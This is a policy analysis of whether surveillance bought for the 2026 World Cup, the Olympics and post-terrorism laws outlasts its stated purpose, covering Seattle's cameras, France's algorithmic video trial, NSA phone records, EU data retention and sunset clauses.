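| World Cup security grant | $625 million | The 11 US host cities |
| Counter-drone grant, first year | $250 million | Host states and the Washington area |
| Counter-drone grant, second year | $250 million | All states and territories |
| Public transport | $100 million | Transit systems in host cities |

Hosts received about $875 million in security money in time for the tournament, much of which is hard to trace. Ranking Digital Rights' *No Fair Play* (2026), a study by a group that assesses technology companies, found that only Atlanta, Boston and Dallas had disclosed any of their intended uses of the main grant. Atlanta expanded its police drone unit, Massachusetts bought monitoring and counter-drone tools, and Dallas expanded its camera network. The study identified at least 21 companies that supplied surveillance technology for the tournament.

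#### Seattle's cameras

Seattle's own records conflict with some accounts that the city revived an old camera network for the World Cup. For example, Techdirt's *World Cup Propels Surveillance To New Heights* (2026) says that the mayor turned on a system that had been "previously shut down".

Seattle's police opened a "real time crime center" in April 2025 with 62 cameras in three areas. Late that year, the city approved an expansion to three more: the Stadium District, the Capitol Hill nightlife area and the area around a high school in the Central District. Katie Wilson, who had campaigned against the expansion, then became mayor. In March 2026, she paused it until an audit of privacy and data rules was complete (Seattle Mayor's Office, *Mayor Wilson announces next steps on surveillance pilot project*, 2026). The Stadium District would still get its cameras because of the World Cup, but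 the police could turn them on only if there was a credible threat. The supplier had not yet delivered those cameras. The 62 existing cameras stayed on, apart from one that overlooked a clinic.

As the tournament approached, Bob Kettle, who chairs the city council's public safety committee, complained that Seattle was "the only one of the 11 host cities without a fully active CCTV system", according to The Center Square's *Seattle mayor criticized again for surveillance camera ban* (2026). Spokane Public Radio's *Seattle will turn on stadium-area cameras during World Cup after all* (2026) reported that Wilson agreed to switch on the new cameras for the tournament three days after Kettle's letter, after a briefing from the police and the FBI.

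Mayor Katie Wilson kept her promise to turn the cameras off again. She did so on 7 July, after Seattle's last match, and opponents of the camera network celebrated, according to Radil (2026), in *Seattle Mayor Katie Wilson turns off Stadium District cameras*. Anyone who stopped following the story that summer would have recorded it as a reversal.

The pause lasted four months. On 10 November, after the audit, Wilson announced that the city would turn the stadium cameras back on and go ahead in the other two areas. KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026) reports that the city still had to work through the audit's recommendations, including rules on how long the police may keep video and who may see it. The interim police chief defended the network by citing its results in ordinary policing, including help in solving 17 homicides. Sundberg (2026),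 in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*, notes that the auditors did not examine cybersecurity, although data security had been one of the mayor's reasons for the pause.

#### Powers and equipment against drones

The largest legal change concerned drones. Until December 2025, no state or local police officer in the United States could legally bring one down. According to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, stadiums and other venues had asked federal agencies for help against drones 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Congress then passed a law that let trained local officers act. The detailed rules took effect on 1 July, almost three weeks into the tournament.

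Funding came faster than the rules. The federal emergency agency awarded the first $250 million 25 days after applications closed, its fastest award of a non-disaster grant. About 60 local officers completed an FBI course in time for the tournament. During the event, federal agencies seized more than 700 drones, though CSIS found that very few of the operators were malicious.

Neither the new legal power nor the equipment was limited to the World Cup. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) points out that states can keep what they bought and that local police will take it over. But the grant ends in September 2028 and won't cover upkeep after that. Los Angeles can use its equipment again when it hosts the Olympics in July 2028. Missouri, which bought $14.2 million worth, will have to decide whether protection against drones is worth paying for with its own money.

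#### Other hosts since July

Kansas City's transport authority started a two-year trial of bus cameras with facial recognition and automatic alerts. It had hoped to have the cameras ready for the World Cup but ran into delays, and it expanded its plans from nine buses to as many as 30. Because the trial was set to last two years, it can't have been meant only for the 39-day tournament.

The State of Mexico, which surrounds much of Mexico City, introduced Nexus, which lets police officers photograph people and check their faces against records. Mexico Business News' *State of Mexico Deploys Nexus Surveillance for 2026 World Cup* (2026) describes its purpose as finding suspects and missing persons, work that continues after the tournament. The technology site TechRound reports that the state's authorities openly plan to keep the tournament's surveillance systems running.

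Some of what hosts kept has little to do with policing. Mexico City improved an early-warning system for infectious diseases because it expected many foreign visitors. *Beyond the FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a statement by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), presents the system as a lasting benefit. PAHO helped build it and so has a reason to praise it, but a city that large has an obvious use for earlier warnings of an epidemic.

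Ranking Digital Rights found that Vancouver was the only one of the 16 host cities whose human rights plan set a clear end date for its cameras. The City of Vancouver's *FWC26 Situational Awareness Common Program* (2026), a privacy assessment, banned facial recognition and limited the cameras' operation to 7 June through 19 July. The city would then switch off and remove the temporary network. These commitments are much more specific than those of 2010, but the city expected to remove its cameras then too, so only an inspection of the sites can show whether it kept its new promise.

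#### Milan-Cortina

The Winter Games of February 2026 took place in Milan, Cortina d'Ampezzo and other parts of northern Italy. Italy had suspended the installation of facial-recognition cameras in public places by local authorities and private companies, except for law enforcement. The suspension was due to end at the close of 2025, only weeks before the Games. If such cameras spread in Milan over the next few years, it will therefore be hard to separate the effect of the Games from that of any change in the rule. Less than a year after the closing ceremony, it is also too early to tell which equipment is permanent.

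### Would the cities have bought the systems anyway?

Much of the record suggests that host cities would have expanded surveillance even without the events. Mexico City is installing 30,400 new street cameras, which will bring its total to 113,814. According to Mexico News Daily's *Over 30,000 new street cameras will make CDMX the most monitored city*, officials chose the sites for their crime rates, public facilities and tourism. Because the city is also a World Cup host, the programme would look like event-driven surveillance even if the tournament had not caused it.

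Seattle allows a closer comparison because the city approved cameras for three areas at the same time, and only one contained a World Cup stadium. The cameras in the stadium area were installed in the spring and used for about a month. The other two areas got none until November, when the mayor approved all three. The World Cup seems to have brought one installation forward by some months. Equipment already on the poles doesn't explain the November decision, since the mayor also approved the two areas that had none. The comparison can't rule out that a tournament without incidents made the mayor more comfortable with cameras everywhere.

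Cities that bid for the Games and lost provide another test of whether a city needs to host them to build a modern camera network. These cities wanted the event and were rich enough to stage it, but did not have to secure it. New York and Paris lost the 2012 Games to London. In August 2012 New York's police unveiled a system that linked about 3,000 cameras with number-plate readers and other sensors, and by the end of that year the Paris police had roughly 1,000 new street cameras. Both cities feared terrorism, as London did. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a large city could build such a network without the Olympics.

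Vancouver is the best evidence that the Games can do more than bring forward an existing trend, because its police had already asked for cameras twice without success. Tamir Israel, a Canadian internet-policy lawyer quoted by Rodriguez and Bowe, thought that the Games had let in technologies that Vancouver "would never otherwise have accepted". "Never" is too strong, because the 2011 riot might have given the police another chance to get cameras. Still, the city had its network before the riot, and for at least the next few years it had more cameras than its earlier politics would have allowed. This ratchet effect was small compared with those in Beijing and London.

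Athens is harder to judge. Greece was very unlikely to spend $1.5 billion on security without the Games, but most European capitals added traffic and police cameras in the following decade. The Games probably explain the size of the purchase and the failed command system, but Athens might well have installed some cameras without them.

In the cost model, when a national government pays for the purchase, the city has to weigh only the running costs. The lasting effect of an event should therefore come from cities that would have refused to pay the full price, or whose voters would have stopped them. In the United States, those cities should be identifiable after September 2028, when the counter-drone grants expire and local governments have to pay for repairs and replacements.

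## France's trial of AI video surveillance, 2023 to 2030

Paris, like London, had thousands of cameras before it hosted the Olympics. For the 2024 Games, France passed a law that let software analyse the images. Because the law had an end date, France has had to decide several times whether to continue, and its official papers record each side's arguments.

### What the 2023 law allowed

Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023 authorised algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment until 31 March 2025. More than 60 deputies had challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, as the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) recounts. The Council allowed the video trial to go ahead.

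According to a Senate review by Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), *Rapport d'information*, the law allowed the software to be used only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could analyse images from the venue, its surroundings, and the public transport and roads leading there. A decree of August 2023 listed eight things the software could detect, such as an abandoned object or a dangerously dense crowd.

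The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data, and it forbade linking the software to other files of personal data. The software could only alert an officer in real time. The officer then looked at the image and decided what to do, because an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use, for at most a month at a time.

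Dumont and de La Gontrie write that French transport operators and local authorities were already using AI video surveillance software before the Games, although its legality was uncertain. In July 2022 the data-protection authority, the CNIL, said that parliament needed to legislate because software for detecting suspicious behaviour changed the degree and nature of surveillance in public places. The Games gave the government an occasion to do so. The new law may even have restricted towns that had bought software on their own initiative, since it set limits where there had been none.

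### How the software performed

The law also required an evaluation. The committee that carried it out, the Comité d'évaluation, had an independent chair, Christian Vigouroux, and included members of parliament and the services that used the software. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*, appeared in January 2025, and the Senate review followed a month later.

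The interior ministry narrowed the trial before it began. It decided not to use drones, although the law allowed them, and ruled out software that keeps learning from the images it processes. It also chose the suppliers, so the four operators could not pick their own software.

| Operator | Software | Where it used the software | Interventions after an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris police | Wintics | Olympics, New Year's Eve, sports events, concerts | 1 |
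| SNCF, the national railway | Wintics | Olympics, torch relay, a music festival, sports events, Christmas markets | 7 |
| RATP, which runs the Paris metro | Wintics | Olympics, national holiday, sports events, concerts | None reported |
| City of Cannes | Videtics | Film festival, Christmas market | None reported |

Together they used the software 47 times, at about 30 events and 70 places, with around 800 cameras. The whole trial cost about €0.9 million.

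Eight hundred cameras is a small number for the railways. According to the Comité d'évaluation, SNCF alone has about 70,000, including 50,000 on trains, and only a few dozen people to watch them. At any given moment, nobody is watching most of the footage. Software that misses half of all incidents could still be useful to SNCF if staff would otherwise miss nearly all of them, provided that false alerts don't take up the staff's time.

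The results depended heavily on what the software was supposed to detect. Dumont and de La Gontrie summarise them as follows.

| Event | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory |
| Person or vehicle going the wrong way | Broadly satisfactory |
| Too many people in one place | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
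| Abandoned object | Uneven |
| Weapon | Uneven, tested only in Cannes |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

The law's main justification was the risk of terrorism, but apart from fires and falls, the software was least reliable at detecting weapons and abandoned bags, the tasks most directly linked to that risk. It was better at detecting when someone had climbed over a barrier. Crowd density also matters for safety because crushes can kill people, but the committee found that even the density alerts had limited practical value so far.

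Only eight alerts led anyone to intervene on the ground. Seven of these were SNCF's, and they mostly concerned people in forbidden areas and, more rarely, abandoned objects. Dividing the total cost by eight gives about €112,500 per intervention, but this figure is a poor measure of the software's value because an officer who checks an alert on screen and sees nothing wrong may also have benefited from it. Dumont and de La Gontrie make this point and add that the quality of the alerts was still uneven.

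#### Why the Games were a poor test

The Olympics justified the trial but also made it harder to learn from. Police officers filled the streets and stations, where they deterred some incidents and noticed others themselves, so the software had less to add. The committee calls the software's value "paradoxically" more limited during the Games. In an ordinary week, with fewer officers around, the same alert might have been more useful, although fewer people would have been free to respond to it.

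Most deployments in the trial were also short. The software ran for 29 days during the Olympics and Paralympics, but other events rarely lasted more than two or three days. Operators had to adjust it for each camera, for example by marking the area where it should look for intruders. A ministry official had to supervise this work throughout, which left less time for it. If a camera needed a week of adjustment, a two-day festival could show little about how well the software worked.

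Even with more time, the share of useful alerts would have been hard to interpret, partly because it does not show how many events the software missed. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts about abandoned bags, and 30 of them are correct. The 30 bags it found could be three-quarters of a total of 40 or a tenth of a total of 300. Someone would have to watch all the footage to find out, and the committee reports that missed events were difficult to measure. It was also sometimes unclear whether an alert was correct. For example, an alert about a suitcase whose owner is buying a coffee five metres away could count as either a success or a false alarm.

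### Too little evidence to keep it or to drop it

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial. The committee took no position on that choice, which it considered political and outside its mission.

All four operators wanted to make the system permanent or at least extend it. Their opinion deserves some weight because they had worked with the software and knew how little their staff could watch without it. But they would not bear the loss of privacy themselves, and a second trial would be easier for them than the first because they had already set up the software and trained staff.

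Sunk costs explain little of this support. The cameras were already in place, and €0.9 million spread over four operators was small enough to write off easily. The operators seem to have wanted the software for what it might do later, since it had done little so far.

The committee found that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties. The CNIL made nine inspections and reported that operators had generally kept to the uses the law allowed, though its files were still open when the Senate review appeared. The committee did find one breach of procedure. The Paris police published the order authorising the software for the start of the Olympics five days after they began using it. The committee also judged that the operators had not informed the public well enough.

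These findings concern brief, closely supervised use of software that does not identify anyone, so they can't show whether the same software would be acceptable if it ran every day. The committee named possible use outside the exceptional setting of the Games as one of the difficulties it faced.

The senators nevertheless suggested widening the trial. Their proposals included allowing uses beyond sporting, recreational and cultural events, giving operators more freedom to choose and configure their software, and letting more types of municipal staff use it. They also wanted better training, clearer information for the public and a stronger evaluation. Widening a trial because the narrow one produced too little evidence is reasonable only if the evaluation also improves.

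### The renewals

The legal history has an interruption that is easy to miss in short accounts.

| Date | Decision | End date of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 May 2023 | Law for the 2024 Olympics | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | Constitutional Council strikes down an extension | Already expired |
| 20 March 2026 | Law for the 2030 Winter Games | 31 December 2027 |
| 21 July 2026 | Parliament adopts the RIPOST law | 31 December 2030 |

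Parliament first tried to extend the trial by amending a bill on security in public transport. The French constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill. The Constitutional Council found no such link, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission to the Council about another law. This was a strict ruling, since two of the trial's four operators ran trains. It concerned only how parliament had passed the extension, so parliament could try again in a suitable bill.

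By then the original authorisation had already expired under its sunset clause. The trial had no legal basis for almost a year, but the reversal was temporary, as in Seattle.

The 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps were the next opportunity to revive the trial. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, a deputy who had held hearings on security for those Games said in committee that algorithmic video was one of two areas in which time had run short in 2024. Officials had tried to reassure her by saying that security preparations for Paris had only sped up two years before the event. The new law revived the trial, but only until the end of 2027, more than two years before the Winter Games it was meant to prepare for.

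The 2027 end date lasted four months. While parliament was considering RIPOST, a broad public order law that also toughens penalties for illegal raves and dangerous street riding, the government proposed moving the end of the trial to 2030. The Greens and the Socialists both tried to keep the 2027 date, but neither succeeded. The Greens argued in their Assemblée nationale amendment that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. The Socialists argued in theirs that the results of the trial were now known.

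#### What the 2026 law changes

The text put to the final vote in the Assemblée nationale (2026) broadens the trial's sole purpose from protecting certain events to preventing terrorism or serious harm to people. Besides events, it covers buildings and places open to the public that are at particular risk, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister sets the list of these places.

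The text also sets different limits on how long each authorisation may last.

| Setting | Length of one authorisation |
| --- | --- |
| Events | One month, renewable |
| Places at risk in exceptional circumstances | Up to three months, renewable |
| Places at permanent risk | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |

French camera permits can last up to five years. A site that used the software from January 2027 to the end of 2030 would need 48 authorisations under the rule for events, or 16 under the rule for exceptional circumstances. A site at permanent risk could need only one. The text requires the authorities to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold, but sets no fixed date for checking them at a site at permanent risk.

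The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 and struck down several parts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The 2030 date and the new category of places remained in the law. The video trial, article 19 of the bill, became article 50 of the published law. La Quadrature du Net's summary of the published law mentions only the three-month period for the new places, so it is uncertain whether the published law kept the much longer period for permanent risk that parliament had voted for.

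The amendments left the ban on facial recognition unchanged, and RIPOST did not legalise AI video surveillance in shops. The Assemblée had approved at first reading a separate trial against shoplifting, to run until 31 December 2027, but the joint committee of both chambers kept the deputy Paul Midy's version of that trial out of RIPOST.

### A longer test or permanence by small steps

Supporters of the extensions can argue that the first trial was too short, and the evaluation supports them on several points. The committee found that the software's usefulness depended on how long it ran and how long each camera had been trained, and the Olympics were an unusual time to test it. The new category also makes sense on this view, because a busy station with normal staffing is a better place to test the software than a stadium surrounded by police.

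La Quadrature du Net calls the same history a "strategy of small steps". It argues that each extension keeps the word "experimental" while the technology becomes part of daily life, and that this prevents a real public debate. In an earlier French case, the intelligence services began testing algorithms under a 2015 law, and parliament later made their use permanent.

The case for a longer test explains the first attempt at renewal better than it explains the decision of July 2026. Moving the end date past the Winter Games was a sensible correction, since the Games would otherwise have taken place without the software. But parliament also widened the trial four months after reviving it, too soon for a new evaluation. In September La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed. If the government had mainly wanted to learn whether the software worked,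 it would have settled that question before adding places.

The trial hasn't moved smoothly towards permanence either. It lapsed for a year, the shops were left out, and facial recognition is still banned. The growth so far has mostly been in legal authority. Most uses under the 2023 law lasted only a few days, so they hardly count as regular use, and the size of the next phase will depend on the minister's list.

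The two readings differ most clearly on what could end the trial. If it is a real test, a bad result should be enough to end it. For instance, the software might run for a year in stations with ordinary staffing and find few incidents that employees would have missed, or produce so many false alerts that checking them takes more time than it saves. The government would need to set the threshold for failure in advance, and the 2026 text does not set one. In the first trial, the software clearly failed at two tasks, detecting fires and detecting people who had fallen. In a real test, the government would drop those two uses, or make suppliers prove that the software had improved at them before anyone relied on it for those tasks again.

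If the trial is a route to permanence, poor results would justify more time and good ones would justify keeping the system, so the trial would stop only for reasons unrelated to performance, such as a court ruling or a new majority in parliament. The 2025 interruption fits this pattern, since the Council's objection did not concern whether the software worked. La Quadrature du Net's reading would be wrong if parliament let the authorisation expire at the end of 2030 because the software had performed badly.

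## Laws and systems adopted after terrorist attacks

Unlike the Olympic Games, a terrorist threat has no clear end date, so a government that introduces surveillance after an attack has no obvious moment to switch it off. Many legislatures have tried to create one with a sunset clause, as France did for its video trial. Enough time has passed since the attacks in London, the United States, Madrid and Paris to see which of the main measures that followed have lasted.

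### London's cordon and cameras

The IRA detonated huge vehicle bombs in the City of London, the capital's financial district, in April 1992 and April 1993. That July the City closed many of its streets to through traffic, and armed police watched the few remaining entrances. Officials began the cordon as an experimental traffic scheme and later made it permanent. When the IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, the police scaled back the checkpoints, but the road closures and cameras stayed. In 1997 the City enlarged the cordon and added number-plate readers.

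The cost model predicts this split because officers at a checkpoint must be paid every day, whereas keeping a street closed costs almost nothing and reduces traffic even in years without bombings.

It is harder to say whether the cordon prevented attacks. The IRA set off no more bombs of that size in the City, but it was observing a ceasefire for much of that time. When it ended the ceasefire in February 1996, it bombed Docklands, a newer business district a few kilometres to the east, and killed two people. The cordon may have protected the City by diverting the bombers elsewhere.

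In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on Underground trains and a bus in London. A traffic cordon could not stop men carrying bombs in rucksacks, and the cameras that filmed them did not prevent the attack. The footage helped the police trace the bombers' route and identify the men who attempted a similar attack two weeks later. Police chiefs had planned a national network of number-plate readers before the bombings, so the attacks can at most have brought it forward. The network now records tens of millions of plates a day, and the police use it for ordinary crime as well as terrorism.

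In 2010, police in Birmingham, England, used counterterrorism money to install more than 200 cameras, some of them hidden, in two largely Muslim areas. They told residents the cameras were meant to fight ordinary crime. After protests, the police suspended the scheme before it started, and they removed the cameras in 2011 even though they had already spent the money.

### American phone records

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. David Medine, then chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, explained the programme to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014).

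An NSA analyst started from a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the three steps would reach 100, then 10,000, then 1,000,000 numbers. Real contacts overlap, but a single seed could still expose the calls of a great many people with no link to terrorism.

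Until early 2006 the programme ran on presidential authorisations, which the president renewed every 30 to 45 days. That implies between 35 and 55 renewals, none by Congress or a court. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court, took over and approved the collection about every 90 days. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed six weeks after the September 2001 attacks.

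The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. In January 2014 PCLOB concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it. The section let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's records before any investigation existed. The board found no evidence of bad faith. It could not identify a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

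A federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in May 2015, and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act a month later, as PCLOB recounts in a later report. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those within two steps of a target. The agency still received about 434 million records in 2018 from orders covering 11 targets.

That May the NSA began deleting everything it had collected under the new law, because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The NSA stopped the programme in early 2019. According to PCLOB, the replacement had cost at least $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Two board members judged that "the game is not worth the candle", though they thought a better-designed programme could succeed. Bulk collection of phone records was therefore reversed, but only after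 more than 13 years, and its smaller successor lasted a few years more.

### Total Information Awareness

Congress ended another American programme, Total Information Awareness (TIA), while fear of new attacks was still strong. TIA was a project of the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and developed software to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and personal records such as credit-card and medical data. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had played a central role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s.

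Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that Congress removed all the programme's funding in September 2003 and closed the office that ran it. The same agreement let intelligence agencies keep using such tools for foreign intelligence. A similar project, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, continued with little publicity and no figure like Poindexter to attract opposition.

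Some parts of TIA also survived. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), citing internal documents and unnamed sources, reported that two of the most important had moved to a research group at the NSA's headquarters.

| Part of TIA | New name | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype that linked the programme's search and analysis tools | Basketball | Funded until at least September 2004, then unclear |
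| Genoa II, which helped analysts anticipate attacks | Topsail | New $3.7 million contract in October 2005, close to cancellation in early 2006 |

The contractor, Hicks & Associates, told its subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and instructed staff to refer to TIA as terminated. In Viola's account, contractors are one of the three groups that keep the security state in place, and in this case a contractor carried the work from one agency to the next.

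Congress stopped a single public programme to combine all these records, but part of the software survived. Congress knowingly let some of the work continue under other agencies, as IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported at the time. Topsail was running out of money by 2006, and the documents did not show that the NSA used TIA's tools to monitor Americans. National Journal's conclusion that Congress had stopped the programme "in name only" therefore goes too far.

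The work that survived may have been worse for privacy than the original programme. The prototype had included technology to protect personal data, and National Journal reported that the new sponsor may have dropped it or scaled it back. Closing a programme that journalists could follow while continuing related classified ones made the remaining work harder to supervise.

### Airports and borders

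The United States took airport screening away from private contractors in November 2001 and gave it to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The agency still screens passengers, but it has changed or dropped many of its methods. In 2004 it abandoned a plan to give every passenger a risk score based partly on commercial data, and it later introduced a narrower system that checks names against watchlists. In 2013 it removed body scanners that produced revealing images, because the manufacturer could not supply software to hide them. In July 2025 it stopped requiring most passengers to take off their shoes, a rule it had introduced in 2006 in response to an attempted bombing in 2001.

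In 2015 American media reported the best-known test of the screening, in which undercover investigators carried fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure doesn't account for would-be attackers whom the checkpoints deterred, but it does show that reliable detection of weapons was not why the agency had kept its methods.

At the border, the government began taking fingerprints and photographs of many foreign visitors in January 2004. In 1996, Congress had asked for a system to record arrivals and departures, so the attacks sped up an older plan. Recording departures took far longer. A rule that lets officials photograph all foreign travellers for facial recognition as they leave took effect only in December 2025.

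Another border programme, begun in 2002, required men from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, to register, give their fingerprints and answer questions. The US government stopped using it in 2011 and abolished it in December 2016. It had produced no known terrorism convictions, and by then the fingerprint system covered most visitors.

### Data retention in the European Union

After bombers killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, European governments proposed making phone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications. The London bombings made the plan more urgent, and the EU adopted its data retention directive in March 2006. It required companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. Unlike the American programme, the directive left the data with the companies, and the police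 had to request it.

The EU's highest court annulled the Data Retention Directive in April 2014, objecting that it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime. But the ruling did not automatically cancel the national laws that governments had passed to comply with the directive. Britain passed an emergency law that July to keep its companies storing data, and replaced it with a lasting one in 2016. France still requires companies to keep data for a year, under an order that the government renews annually. The order relies on an exception that the EU court created in 2020 for serious threats to national security.

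Germany came closest to abandoning data retention. Its constitutional court struck down the national law in 2010, and a second law, passed in 2015, was hardly applied before the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2022. But the parties that formed a government in 2025 agreed to require companies to store IP addresses for three months.

Germany's years without data retention also provide evidence on whether retention worked. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg found no sign that police solved a smaller share of crimes after the 2010 ruling. However, a loss in the few cases that depend on old records could easily go unnoticed in national crime figures, and terrorism is too rare to show up in them. The European Commission, which defended the directive, pointed out that authorities made more than two million requests for data a year. This shows that the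 police found the data convenient, but not how many cases would have failed without it.

### Algorithms and emergency powers in France

In July 2015, six months after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, France allowed its intelligence services to run algorithms on phone and internet connection data. The algorithms look for patterns of communication that may indicate a terrorist threat, and officials need separate permission to identify the person behind an alert. Parliament set the power to expire in December 2018.

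The services received approval for their first algorithm only in October 2017. Parliament extended the trial to 2020 that month, before the algorithm could have produced results worth assessing. After another one-year extension, parliament made the power permanent in July 2021. The government had reported to parliament on the results, but it kept the important details secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the algorithms have stopped an attack. In 2024 parliament also allowed the services to use algorithms to detect foreign interference, on a trial basis.

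President Hollande declared a state of emergency after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. This let police search homes and confine people to a district without a judge's approval. The emergency was meant to last 12 days but lasted almost two years, and a 2017 law then put many of its provisions into ordinary law, as VORTEX's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* describes. That law had a sunset clause set for the end of 2020, which Parliament extended once and then removed in 2021.

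The permanent powers are narrower than the originals. Under the 2017 law, for example, police need a judge's permission to search a home. In July 2016, well before parliament made the powers permanent, a parliamentary inquiry found that the state of emergency had made only a limited contribution to security, mostly in its first weeks.

### How often sunset clauses ended a power

The Patriot Act is a rare case in this field because there is a complete list of its provisions from before anyone knew which would last. CDT's *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), a briefing by a digital-rights group in Washington, counted more than 150 provisions, of which 16 had an expiry date. Some of the most controversial had none. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. The other two were Section 215 and a provision for "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. Both lapsed in March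 2020, which means about 1% of the act's provisions expired.

Some of the other powers lasted and others did not. Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target.

| Power | Extensions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 215 and roving wiretaps | At least 8 | Lapsed in March 2020 |
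| Section 702 | At least 7 | Lapsed in June 2026, renewal under debate |
| British detention of terrorism suspects for 28 days without charge | 4 | Lapsed in January 2011 |
| French intelligence algorithms | 2 | Permanent since 2021 |
| French emergency measures in the 2017 law | 1 | Permanent since 2021 |

An expiry can also take effect slowly. *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions That Expired* (Liu, 2021) notes that the powers that lapsed in 2020 remain available for investigations that began before then. For new investigations, according to the Department of Justice, the law reverted to its wording on 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act took effect. The FBI could still obtain the few kinds of business records that the older law covered, such as car rental records.

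#### Renewals by presidents

Some powers come up for renewal often, but only the executive has to agree. This was true of the phone records programme in its first years, and it is true of national emergencies in the United States. Under a 1976 law, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. By 2025 presidents had declared more than 80, and over 40 were still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Presidents have repeatedly renewed the one that President Bush declared three days after the September 2001 attacks. Most of these emergencies support financial sanctions, so the count is weak evidence about surveillance. But it does suggest that a short deadline achieves little when the person who wants the power also decides whether to renew it.

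#### How closely parliaments looked

Parliaments have often reviewed such powers superficially, and the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes several British examples. In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords, including the responsible minister, spoke on whether to renew a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2006 only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing "control orders", which restricted suspects' movements. A committee later spent 32 minutes considering a five-year extension of the measures that replaced control orders. Members complained that ministers had told them almost nothing about how the powers had worked.

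Lynch (2012), in *The Impact of Post-Enactment Review on Anti-Terrorism Laws*, compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain and found that reviews often had only "muted success" in improving such laws. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, treat the quality of the review as central to whether a sunset clause works. Secrecy made the problem worse in the United States, where Congress renewed Section 215 several times while the public, and some of the members voting, did not know that the NSA was using it to collect nearly everyone's phone records.

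#### Do sunset clauses make matters worse?

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that legislators who doubt a harsh law accept it because a sunset clause makes it temporary, and that later renewals keep it in place. For example, Australia's domestic intelligence agency gained special powers to question and detain people in 2003. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) reports that a three-year sunset clause was a condition of support from both main parties. In 2006 parliament extended the powers for ten years. The agency never used the detention power, but parliament did not abolish it until 2020, when it also widened the power to question people.

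This objection applies only if a law needed its sunset clause to pass. The Patriot Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, so it would almost certainly have passed without expiry dates, and the 16 provisions that had them would have been permanent from the start.

Berman was also writing before the American lapses of 2015, 2020 and 2026. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without a deadline in 2015, Congress might have kept arguing about bulk collection and left it in place. That seems right, because a law with no end date stays in force when legislators can't agree, whereas a sunset clause makes it expire unless they act. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, similarly presents the recurring renewals of Section 702 as evidence that deadlines make Congress deliberate.

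### What ended the powers that lapsed

Court rulings led to the end of several of these measures. Britain's highest court ruled against indefinite detention in December 2004, and parliament let the power lapse three months later. The EU court annulled the data retention directive. Nobody outside the government could challenge the bulk collection of phone records until a leak revealed it. The programme that replaced it ended because of its cost, technical faults and meagre results. Britain's 28-day detention limit lapsed after a change of government, by which time the police had held nobody for longer than 14 days since 2007.

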